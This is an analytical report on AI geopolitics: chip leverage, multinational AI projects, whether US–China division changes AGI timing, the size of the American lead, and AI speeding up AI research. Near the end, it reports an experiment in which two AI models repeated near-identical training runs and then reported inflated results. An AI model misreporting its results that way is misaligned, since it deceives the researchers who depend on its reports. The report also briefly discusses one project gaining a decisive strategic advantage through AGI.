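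The Commission defends itself by saying, correctly, that the declaration is a political statement with no legal force. But this also means the EU gained no enforceable right to American chips or models by signing it. García-Herrero thinks Europe can combine autonomy with membership only until someone forces it to choose.

Europe has more bargaining power than Singapore or Kazakhstan because both the American and Chinese sides need machines from the Dutch company ASML to make advanced chips. García-Herrero argues that Europe is giving this leverage to the United States "virtually for free", and that it will last only if the EU as a whole uses it instead of leaving it to the Netherlands. The Elcano Royal Institute also finds that the lack of a common semiconductor policy weakens Europe's position.

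Europe would find it difficult to use ASML as a threat, however, because stopping its machines from reaching TSMC would reduce the supply of chips that Europe's own data centres buy. Bargaining for a guaranteed share of those chips would be more credible. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, describes something like this. Europe now has about 5% of the world's AI compute, measured by electrical power, and the forecast projects only slightly more than 5% in 2031. With a much more ambitious policy, which includes using its position in the supply chain, Europe might reach 15%. About nine of the ten extra percentage points would come from the American share, so Washington would have to accept a smaller lead over the rest of the world.

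### Options for countries without a frontier developer

The simplest way for a country with no leading AI developer to get advanced AI is to align with one of the two powers. The United Arab Emirates has largely done this through Pax Silica and a separate AI partnership with Washington. Its companies can use strong American models without paying to develop them, but Washington can cut off that access, as it did in June. Hosting large data centres offers some protection. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a place with a meaningful share of the world's compute.

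Hedging means using technology from both coalitions, for example by running Chinese open-weight models on Nvidia chips. This is cheap and can continue through a diplomatic quarrel, but it is a weaker plan for getting access to AGI, because developers may not release its weights.

Countries can also specialise in something that others need, as South Korea does with memory and the Netherlands does with lithography. This gives them bargaining power without the cost of training a leading model, but they might lose it after AGI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) predicts that AI at or above human level will speed up innovation in the other layers of the stack. If so, the owner of an AGI could use it to design replacements for its suppliers' products, although building the factories would still take time.

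The remaining option is to pool resources and build a frontier model together.

### The blueprint for a multinational project

Abecassis and 28 colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, argue for pooling in a memo published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative. They address it to "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Without pooling, they argue, these countries will be dependent if they adopt American or Chinese systems and weak if they refuse them.

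Their economic argument starts from the difference between training a model and using it. The cost of use grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. Training is a large fixed cost that is the same whether one country or twenty will use the result. Ten countries that each train a national model pay that cost ten times and probably get ten models behind the frontier, while a partnership pays it once. The memo projects these costs in billions of dollars:

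| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| One leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These figures extend past trends, in which training costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year and cluster costs by a factor of 1.9. They are not annual budgets, since a laboratory may need several runs a year and many smaller experiments. The memo describes its estimates as unreliable and cites much higher ones, including a forecast that clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

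The memo also finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. It proposes to "call home" many of them by offering good salaries, serious computing power and a commitment to responsible development. The partnership could have a few central sites, as the physics laboratory CERN does, and give members access to its models. Even if it never reached the frontier, its members would gain trained people, data and infrastructure.

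The talent figure is less impressive than it looks. It counts a Canadian who has spent ten years at an American laboratory as potential talent for the partnership, and citations reflect influential old papers more than recent work on training large models, which companies often keep secret. The memo says that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite abundant compute and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. A new international body would have to recruit more successfully than Meta did, probably with less money.

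It would also start with very little compute. The memo credits the G7 countries other than the United States with the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. The smaller figure is about as much as Huawei has at its Horinger site, though it leaves out some unrecorded clusters and possible members such as South Korea and India. The EU plans five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. If every chip matched an H100, the five would have at least two fifths of the compute already at Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The memo values the EU's commitments at more than €20 billion, roughly the price it projects for one leading cluster in 2028.

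The memo argues that a partnership need not match American spending, because it could choose promising research directions that depend less on scale. The memo cites DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that came close to the frontier for less money. This is a reasonable strategy for staying a few months behind the frontier, but a riskier way to reach AGI first, because a rival with ten times the compute can test many more ideas and copy the successful ones once they become known.

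The most serious problem is that the project would need American chips. The memo acknowledges in its notes that getting enough computing power means, in practice, getting processors produced by the United States. A partnership meant to free its members from dependence on the United States would therefore need the American government's permission to buy its main input, at a time when American laboratories cannot get enough chips themselves. The American government might agree if it thought the project would help it against China. But many of the strongest candidates for membership, including Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom, belong to Pax Silica, and the draft letter's warning about "duplicative initiatives" was broad enough to cover a rival to America's own laboratories.

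## Whether division speeds up or slows down progress towards AGI

Dividing AI into national networks probably changes the date of the first AGI by months, and could make it earlier or later. Division spreads compute over rival projects and makes it harder for ideas and researchers to move between countries. But rivalry can raise spending and discourage caution, and laboratories short of chips may find methods that others would have missed. Most of these effects have been measured in numbers of papers, patents or income, which are hard to convert into months of progress gained or lost.

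### What pooled compute would save

Suppose that AGI needs a certain amount of compute in one project, and that compute grows by a constant factor every year. The cost of dividing compute is then:

delay in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

R is the compute a pooled project would have, divided by the compute the leading project has without pooling. The yearly growth factor is g, and ln is the natural logarithm.

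If the United States were a single project with 75% of the world's compute, pooling would raise its share to 100%, so R would be 100/75, or 1.33. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, the world's AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. The delay is therefore the natural logarithm of 1.33 (0.288) divided by that of 3.3 (1.194), which is 0.24 years, or about three months. The delay is short because compute grows so fast that the United States would have a third more in three months without any pooling.

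The formula assumes that shares and growth stay constant and that a pooled project could use every chip as effectively as the leader does. It also assumes that pooling doesn't change how many chips the world makes or how fast algorithms improve, and that compute determines when AGI arrives.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give some support to the last assumption. They study "time horizon", the AI evaluator METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. Time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They show that if spending on compute also produces better algorithms, growth in time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, they find that AI would handle month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years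 later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. Their model rules out AI that rapidly improves itself through software alone, so its forecasts could become inaccurate as AGI approaches.

Those seven years come from slower growth in compute, which matters far more than how countries share it. Slower growth also makes pooling more valuable. If the world's compute grew by only 50% a year, pooling would save the United States about eight and a half months instead of three. Such a slowdown is plausible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts spending on AI infrastructure at nearly $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. It argues that the leading laboratories cannot quadruple their compute every year for long unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

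*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a later stage, from AI that can automate coding to AI that surpasses human experts in every science. Compute doubles every six months in this model, but a laboratory that quadruples its research compute only doubles its pace. The stage takes 18 months at full speed. A leader that gained a third more compute at the start would work about 15% faster and finish about a month and a half sooner.

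A single world project is not the realistic alternative to division, however, because American compute is itself split among companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The whole world had roughly 16 million in operation. The formula gives these savings for OpenAI, the largest user:

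| What OpenAI would pool with | R | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| The other four laboratories | 3.5 | 13 months |
| All American compute | 6.9 | 19 months |
| All the world's compute | 9.2 | 22 months |

The barriers between American companies therefore delay OpenAI far more than the border with the rest of the world does. These time savings are upper limits, since no project could take over all the chips that now choose advertisements or serve cloud customers. Companies can also lower the barriers without a treaty. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of its rival xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Relative to its compute at the end of 2025, Anthropic gained about two months from the deal, not much less than the United States would gain by pooling compute with the rest of the world.

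Without national networks, Chinese and American companies would still be rivals, but the Chinese ones could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Chip production already limits how fast American companies can expand, so some of those chips would otherwise have gone to them. If the American share fell from 75% to 60%, American laboratories would reach any given amount of compute about two months later. Export controls could therefore make the first AGI arrive slightly sooner by concentrating chips in the country that is ahead.

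### Researchers and ideas

Splitting compute wastes less if the separate projects can learn from each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a similar model to study pauses in AI development. In that model, a project with a quarter of the leader's compute has half the leader's research capacity. At that ratio, two projects could achieve more than one project with the same total compute, provided they tried different things and shared the results. Two secretive projects would repeat many of each other's experiments.

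American and Chinese AI researchers had different sets of partners well before the chip controls. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) covers nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, and compares the links between countries with those in randomised networks. From 2017 to 2021 the United States had significant research links with 46 countries, while China had them with 17, mainly its neighbours and allies.

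Collaboration between the two countries has since weakened. According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), the number of joint US–Chinese AI publications roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew only 2.1% in 2021. The share of machine-learning papers with authors from more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024, which the study links to less collaboration between China and the United States.

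It is less clear that politics caused the change. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) finds that the internationally co-authored share of China's papers fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields it could analyse. The share fell by 17.3 percentage points in psychology but only 2.7 in engineering. If governments' security worries were the main cause, it should have fallen more in engineering than in psychology. The study's main explanation is that China's research capacity grew, so its scientists wrote more papers without foreign help. The number of joint papers could have held steady or even risen while their share fell. But these figures end in 2022, the year of the first broad chip controls, so they cannot rule out a larger political effect since then.

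Losing collaboration may hurt research more than one would expect from the number of papers alone. AlShebli and colleagues (2024), cited in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026), report that Chinese and American researchers produce more impactful AI research when they work together. Part of this difference could be due to selection, since the best researchers in each country find it easiest to attract partners in the other.

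Fewer researchers are also moving to the United States. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers arriving has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Its data leave out talent in China, so they cannot show whether Chinese researchers are staying at home or returning there, but they suggest that something broader than rivalry with China is discouraging people from coming. A long shortage of newcomers would do more damage to research than the immediate drop, which probably has a modest effect because the United States still has about 220,000 AI authors and inventors, more than four times as many as India, the next country in the data.

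Companies keep many ideas from circulating even within one country. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted in 2025. Industry contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers published in 2022, but only six of the top 100 from 2024. A researcher at Stanford, like one in China, often cannot learn how OpenAI trains its models. Ending the national division would not make OpenAI publish its methods, so division causes only part of the present secrecy.

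### Economic models of decoupling

*Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, uses simulations to estimate what countries would lose if technology split into blocs. It considers three splits: China from the United States, China from the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and a three-way split between China, the United States and Germany. In each case the rivals stop almost all trade with each other in high-tech goods. The paper simulates each split twice, once with other countries free to trade with everyone and once with each country forced to join the side it trades with most.

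In these simulations, countries lose because they trade less, shift workers and capital into industries where they are less productive, and learn less from foreign research. To estimate the loss of learning, Cerdeiro and colleagues compared productivity in each industry with research spending at home and abroad, and used patent citations to judge how much foreign knowledge each country could reach. They found that foreign research had added 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the leading countries between 2000 and 2013. In the simulations, learning between the separated countries stops for eight years and then recovers over the next three. Total losses reach about 5% of GDP for many economies.

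*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2023), which updates a 2022 World Trade Organization paper, divides the world into ten regions and groups them into two blocs by how countries vote at the United Nations. It raises the cost of trade between the blocs until that trade falls by 98%, and simulates the effects to 2040. Producers in the model get new ideas from the goods they import, so a country's productivity grows faster when it buys from more productive suppliers. Real incomes fall by 1% to 8% in the Western bloc and by 8% to 12% in the Eastern bloc, which includes China, Russia and India. If the blocs decouple only in electronic equipment, the losses are 0.4% to 1.9%. This case is closer to the present division of AI, but still more extreme.

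The two models differ on how much the United States needs Chinese ideas. Innovation in the Western bloc hardly changes in Góes and Bekkers' simulation. But in the IMF simulation by Cerdeiro and colleagues, when only China and the United States decouple, the United States loses almost as much as China from reduced learning. The difference comes largely from how each model measures knowledge. Góes and Bekkers infer it from average labour productivity, which is lower in China. Cerdeiro and colleagues use research spending and patents, and even after marking down China's research figures, they find that China is among the most important foreign sources of knowledge for the United States. The second approach fits AI better, because China's average labour productivity is a poor guide to the skill of DeepSeek's engineers.

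Newer models deal with AI itself. Eichengreen and colleagues conclude that fragmentation slows the international spread of AI by restricting flows of technology and data and reducing cross-border investment. The OECD's *AI meets trade* (2026) uses a model of many trading countries to estimate how much AI will raise incomes over the next decade. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries, and that better access to the technology would narrow this gap but not close it. A column from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, describes a related model in which AI raises each region's productivity according to the region's exposure to AI, preparedness for it and access to it.

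All these models estimate income, not the timing of AGI. In the AI models, economists assume how capable AI becomes and then calculate who benefits, so the models cannot show whether division would delay a breakthrough. A divided world might be 5% poorer and still reach AGI sooner if governments and companies spent a larger share of their income on it. The estimates of learning from abroad are the most relevant, but they cover whole industries over many years, so they cannot be used to calculate how many months a leading laboratory would lose if it could no longer read Chinese papers.

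### Whether rivalry pays for the race

Rivalry between states brings AGI closer only if it leads to investment that competition between companies would not. In the United States, commercial motives seem to explain most of the spending. Epoch AI traces the investment boom to ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2022 and which soon had hundreds of millions of users. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled the following year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed large new compute deals with Amazon and Google. Stanford HAI also attributes the expansion to the big cloud companies and to sustained demand for training and running models.

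The way AI chips are used supports the same conclusion. The five best-resourced laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Companies used some of the rest to recommend videos and posts to social media users, which is unrelated to reaching AGI before China.

This evidence is indirect, since a company can want customers and also believe it must stay ahead of China. The two motives can't be separated by timing either, because ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first broad chip controls. State rivalry probably explains more of the investment in China, where the government treats technological self-reliance as a national priority. But American companies spent ten times as much on data centres in 2025, so even if rivalry explained all the Chinese spending, it would add little to the compute of whoever is closest to AGI.

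If a fifth of the leader's compute existed only because of rivalry, the delay formula implies that the leader would be about two months further back without that rivalry. A change in the growth rate would have a larger effect over time. If rivalry raised the growth of compute from 3.0 to 3.3 times a year for five years, the leader would have about 60% more compute at the end, an advantage of about five months. Both cases are illustrations, but they show that rivalry would have to explain a large part of investment to move AGI by a year.

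Rivalry could also reduce investment if American chip companies lose their Chinese customers. There is little evidence of that harm so far. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty firms by the think tank CSIS, which found that the chip controls had not reduced the firms' innovation.

Besides raising money, rivalry can make laboratories and governments less willing to slow down. Cutting safety research, however, would save little time. In its standard case, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that a laboratory uses 50% of its compute for research on more capable AI, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers. The model's equations imply that moving all the safety compute into capability research would shorten the 18-month stage by only about two weeks. Moving half of the customers' compute would save about two months, but the laboratory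 would lose revenue that helps pay for more chips.

A pause would matter much more. If the leading laboratories stopped for six months, AGI would arrive up to six months later, with a shorter delay if they kept adding chips during the pause. If fear of a rival prevents such a pause, AGI arrives earlier by the same amount. This could easily be rivalry's largest effect on timing, and it is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe the pauses that would have happened in a less divided world.

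Rivalry can also lead to restrictions. An order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026, if it lasted longer, could slow a leading laboratory more than any extra spending sped it up.

### Innovation under chip constraints

Laboratories that cannot buy enough chips have a strong reason to get more out of each one. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American export limits. The shortage could speed up progress towards AGI if it led Chinese researchers to methods that nobody would otherwise have found so soon.

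Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for such a shift in policy documents, model releases, scientific papers, patents and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers put relatively more emphasis on compressing models, running them more efficiently, adapting them with less computation and fitting them onto small devices. Programmers also made more copies of language-model projects on GitHub to work on around major American policy announcements. Projects associated with China gained an extra 0.143 copies each per week, or about one every seven weeks. This was a small increase, but about twelve times the 0.012 for American projects.

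These associations do not prove that the controls caused the change. Beijing had promoted open-source technology since at least 2015, and interest in language models was rising everywhere after 2022. Researchers outside China also had reasons to economise. Running a model as good as GPT-3.5 became over 280 times cheaper in the two years or so after November 2022, although American laboratories could buy the best chips throughout. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, built by the American non-profit Ai2, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but, according to Stanford HAI, performs comparably on several benchmarks. Small budgets, like export controls, can evidently encourage efficiency.

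Still, even a modest discovery could make up for the time lost by dividing compute. A method that made every chip a third more productive would save the leader three months, as much as having all the compute outside the United States would. But if the leader would have found the same method a month later anyway, division would have saved it at most a month.

The leader also has to learn about the discovery, and at present it usually can. Jin and colleagues find that American and Chinese scientists use Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, and that researchers at American companies also work with them. American patents almost never mention Chinese models, probably partly because companies' lawyers are wary of naming them. An American laboratory that learns of an efficient method can apply it to far more chips than the method's inventor has, so methods that Chinese laboratories develop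 because chips are scarce may speed up American AI more than Chinese AI.

Some of the work that scarcity produces is of little use at the frontier. Jin and colleagues find that programmers' adaptations of open models often match or beat the originals, but that their advantage is greatest for small models and shrinks as models grow. Other work only solves problems that division created. Engineers who spend months getting a model to train on Huawei's chips would not have to do so if they could buy Nvidia's.

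The Cold War gives little reason to expect export controls to have a large effect on a rival's progress. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Hoover Institution review of historical studies, which found no substantial evidence that Western export controls significantly affected Soviet technological development. But AI depends more heavily on a few foreign products than most Soviet technology did, so controls on chips may have more effect.

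### The likely direction of the combined effect

The firmest estimates are for the delay from dividing compute, which is about three months compared with a single world project and close to zero compared with the more realistic alternative of competing companies that trade freely. Collaboration and migration can also be measured, but no accepted method converts them into months of progress towards AGI. The effects of rivalry on investment and caution, and of chip shortages on new methods, are still largely matters of judgement.

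The present partial separation probably brings the first AGI slightly closer. The leading American laboratories get priority access to most of the world's best chips, can still read Chinese papers and download Chinese models, and can cite Chinese competition whenever someone proposes that they slow down. Full separation would more likely delay AGI, because these laboratories would lose access to Chinese ideas and gain hardly any compute.

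A war could cause a much longer delay. If it closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan for a year, it would nearly stop the growth in compute on which all these estimates depend.

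## Whether a lead of months would give one state control of AGI

American AI models have led Chinese ones by an average of seven months since 2023. At the usual pace of progress, a lead of that size would probably not give the United States control of AGI, because China would have its own AGI before anyone could build much with the first. The lead would matter far more if AI made AI research many times faster just as one country pulled ahead. One leading American company seems to have roughly doubled its pace of progress, probably in large part because of AI, but AI cannot yet do this research by itself. A company would also be the first to have AGI, and its government would have to gain control of it before using it against anyone.

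### How far behind China is

Epoch AI measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and the best Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months. For instance, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 145 in December 2025, slightly below OpenAI's o3, which scored 147 and was seven and a half months older.

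Stanford HAI's 2026 index, by contrast, described the gap as effectively closed. It put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, using ratings from people who voted between pairs of answers. Such votes are a poor guide to progress towards AGI, because people mostly ask questions that several models can answer well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, found a clearer gap when it evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark, with the largest differences in software engineering and cybersecurity. The department had a political interest in that result, but long technical tasks plausibly separate strong models better than everyday questions do.

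The argument flared up again on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, then worked out China's lag from two indexes, one by the testing company Artificial Analysis and the other Epoch AI's ECI:

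| | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| K3's lag behind the American models closest to it | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Lag between the two countries' trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| When China overtakes if the trends continue | Late 2027 | Never |

The indexes give different results because they combine benchmark scores differently. Artificial Analysis chooses how much each benchmark counts, and gives 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 handles well. Epoch AI estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the level of ability that best fits all of a model's scores. Doing well on easy benchmarks adds little to a model's score on this scale, and K3 was weaker on the hard ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it did worse than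 GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

The ECI is the better guide to AGI because AGI is general by definition. But a country might not need a general lead to speed up its AI research. K3 matched Fable 5, the best American model, at writing kernels, the small programs that make AI run efficiently on chips. Faster kernels let researchers run more experiments on the same hardware, which is especially useful to a country short of chips.

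These lags measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. Control of AGI would depend instead on how long China needed to match what the United States already had. That takes longer than the measured lag if the leader has been speeding up. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, after 11 months, with a range of about nine to 14.

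The frontier has since moved further, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 174 on the ECI in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). scaling01 gives Moonshot's K3 a preliminary score of about 156 and estimates that Moonshot is improving by 13.8 points a year. At that rate, Moonshot would reach 174 in November 2027, a year after Anthropic. This is a rough calculation from one Chinese laboratory's trend, and another could get there sooner.

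All these figures depend on when companies release their models. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suspects that American laboratories were holding back their strongest models in July because they were unsure what the government would allow, and adds that their longer safety testing could hide another month of the lead. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too. But as AGI approaches, the public record will become a worse guide to the lead, because the leader will have more reasons to withhold its best model.

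### Why the lead is shorter than the compute gap implies

If the United States has five times as much compute as China, and compute grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, the delay formula implies a lead of about 16 months. With the newer figures of 72% and 10%, it implies a lead of about 20 months. The measured lead is seven months, which the formula would give if the United States had only twice as much compute as China.

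Part of the difference comes from comparing countries when the race is between laboratories. Several American companies split the country's compute and use much of it to serve customers. Chinese laboratories also use rented and smuggled chips that the national totals can miss.

Following is also easier than leading. A laboratory that knows a method works can skip many of the experiments that its discoverer needed, even if it has to reconstruct the details. Distillation helps as well. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing attempts to distil its models to Chinese laboratories, but no one outside those laboratories knows how much they gained. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 finds that Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since the second half of 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation or training aimed at popular benchmarks could explain this.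 So could luck, because the comparison picks out the two fastest-improving Chinese companies.

Finally, benchmarks don't measure all the benefits of having more compute. A model that needs twice as many chips as another to reach the same answers gets the same score.

The seven-month lead was therefore measured while Chinese laboratories could study American products. If American laboratories stopped selling access to their best models before AGI, Chinese laboratories could no longer distil them (train their own models on the outputs) and would know less about which methods had worked. The lead might then grow towards the 16 or 20 months expected from compute alone, even if no American laboratory worked faster.

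### How a lead could grow

The best argument that a lead of months matters is that AI will take over AI research. If research becomes ten times faster once AI reaches a certain level, a country that reaches that level seven months before another would make progress in those seven months that would once have taken 70. For comparison, AI went from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2 in 44 months.

The follower is still seven months behind in calendar time, and will stay seven months behind if it gets the same speed-up when it reaches the threshold, but the difference in ability between the two countries' best AI systems grows. An army whose AI is seven months out of date today has a small disadvantage, whereas one whose AI is 70 months out of date might be unable to understand what its opponent was doing.

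This conclusion depends on how suddenly research speeds up. If the pace rose steadily to ten times its old rate over two years, the leader would be ahead by only 16 months of progress at the old rate when the follower reached the threshold. The gap would still eventually approach 70 months, but the follower would have about two more years to steal the leader's model, negotiate or find a method of its own.

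The effect of a lead also depends on how long the faster pace lasts. If the leader exhausted the easy improvements after a year and returned to its old speed, its great superiority would be temporary. The follower, still in its own fast year, would quickly narrow the gap, and 19 months after the leader crossed the threshold, the lead would be back to seven months of ordinary progress.

A shortage of chips would put the follower further behind. Automated researchers and their experiments both need chips, so a country with a fifth of the leader's compute could run fewer researchers and test fewer of their ideas. In the model described earlier, in which a laboratory needs four times the compute to double its pace, such a country would work at about 45% of the leader's speed. A year after crossing the threshold, it would have made as much progress as 54 months of work at the old pace, while the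 leader would have made 190 months' worth. In this case, restricted access to chips would matter more than the original head start, because the lead would keep growing after both countries had automated their research.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal performance data and staffing and computing records, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

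At double speed, a seven-month lead equals 14 months of progress at the old pace. However, the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The published evidence is also limited, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

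Another explanation for the doubling is reasoning models, which reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) teaches to work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Reasoning models were the likely cause of that speedup. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 looks similar, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

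This matters for the lead because a follower can copy a method but might not be able to match a growing number of automated researchers. If reasoning models caused both accelerations, each company sped up once, and the follower caught up when its own speed-up came. The argument that a lead compounds holds only if the speed-up keeps increasing or the follower cannot copy it.

Evidence of a much greater acceleration came in November, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of its code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

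A sevenfold fall in loss does not mean a sevenfold increase in useful progress. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's loss curve. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have since suggested that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. This could explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend while the ECI did not.

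The loss may also have fallen because OpenAI worked through a backlog of improvements. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had struggled to train larger base models for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied two years of ideas and then used the extra chips it had acquired, the loss would fall steeply for a few months without much help from AI. gw does not claim to have shown this, but it is a simpler explanation than self-improving AI, and the data published so far do not rule it out.

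Tests of whether AI can do research alone have given much weaker results. In an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new method for the later stages of training. Epoch AI judged the results against a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and it seems to have copied earlier work. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

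Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and then reported inflated results. A laboratory that relied on them would need people to check all their work. Newer models did better but still fell short of the original paper's results, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. Epoch AI concludes that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

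These results are compatible with METR's. A researcher whose AI writes code and runs experiments can work twice as fast even if the AI would achieve little alone. But a tenfold speed-up probably requires AI to make most of the decisions too, because human judgement would otherwise become the slowest step.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, divides the possible feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. If each cycle is quicker than the last, even with a fixed number of chips, progress will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, because a modest rise in ECI at Anthropic seems to have produced a lot of extra labour. He is less sure about the second step, because extra labour may achieve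 little if researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas on. Anthropic's doubling is evidence against the most extreme version of that worry, but not against a limit at several times today's pace. He concludes that it "could still go either way".

Some research also needs large experiments. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with made-up numbers, of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a very large one four times as efficient. Davidson expects such methods to slow a runaway acceleration only slightly. They could still matter a good deal in competition between countries, because a laboratory that can do only small runs might test such a method, see little gain and discard it.

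The compounding that the argument relies on has perhaps begun, but it is still far too slow for the argument to hold. A twofold acceleration would make the American lead more valuable but not decisive. The failures of October 2026 do not establish a lasting limit, since Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

### From better AI to power over other states

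In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that whether one project gains a "decisive strategic advantage" depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to something far greater. If this takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen. A seven-month lead falls into this uncertain middle case unless the most important part of the change takes less than seven months.

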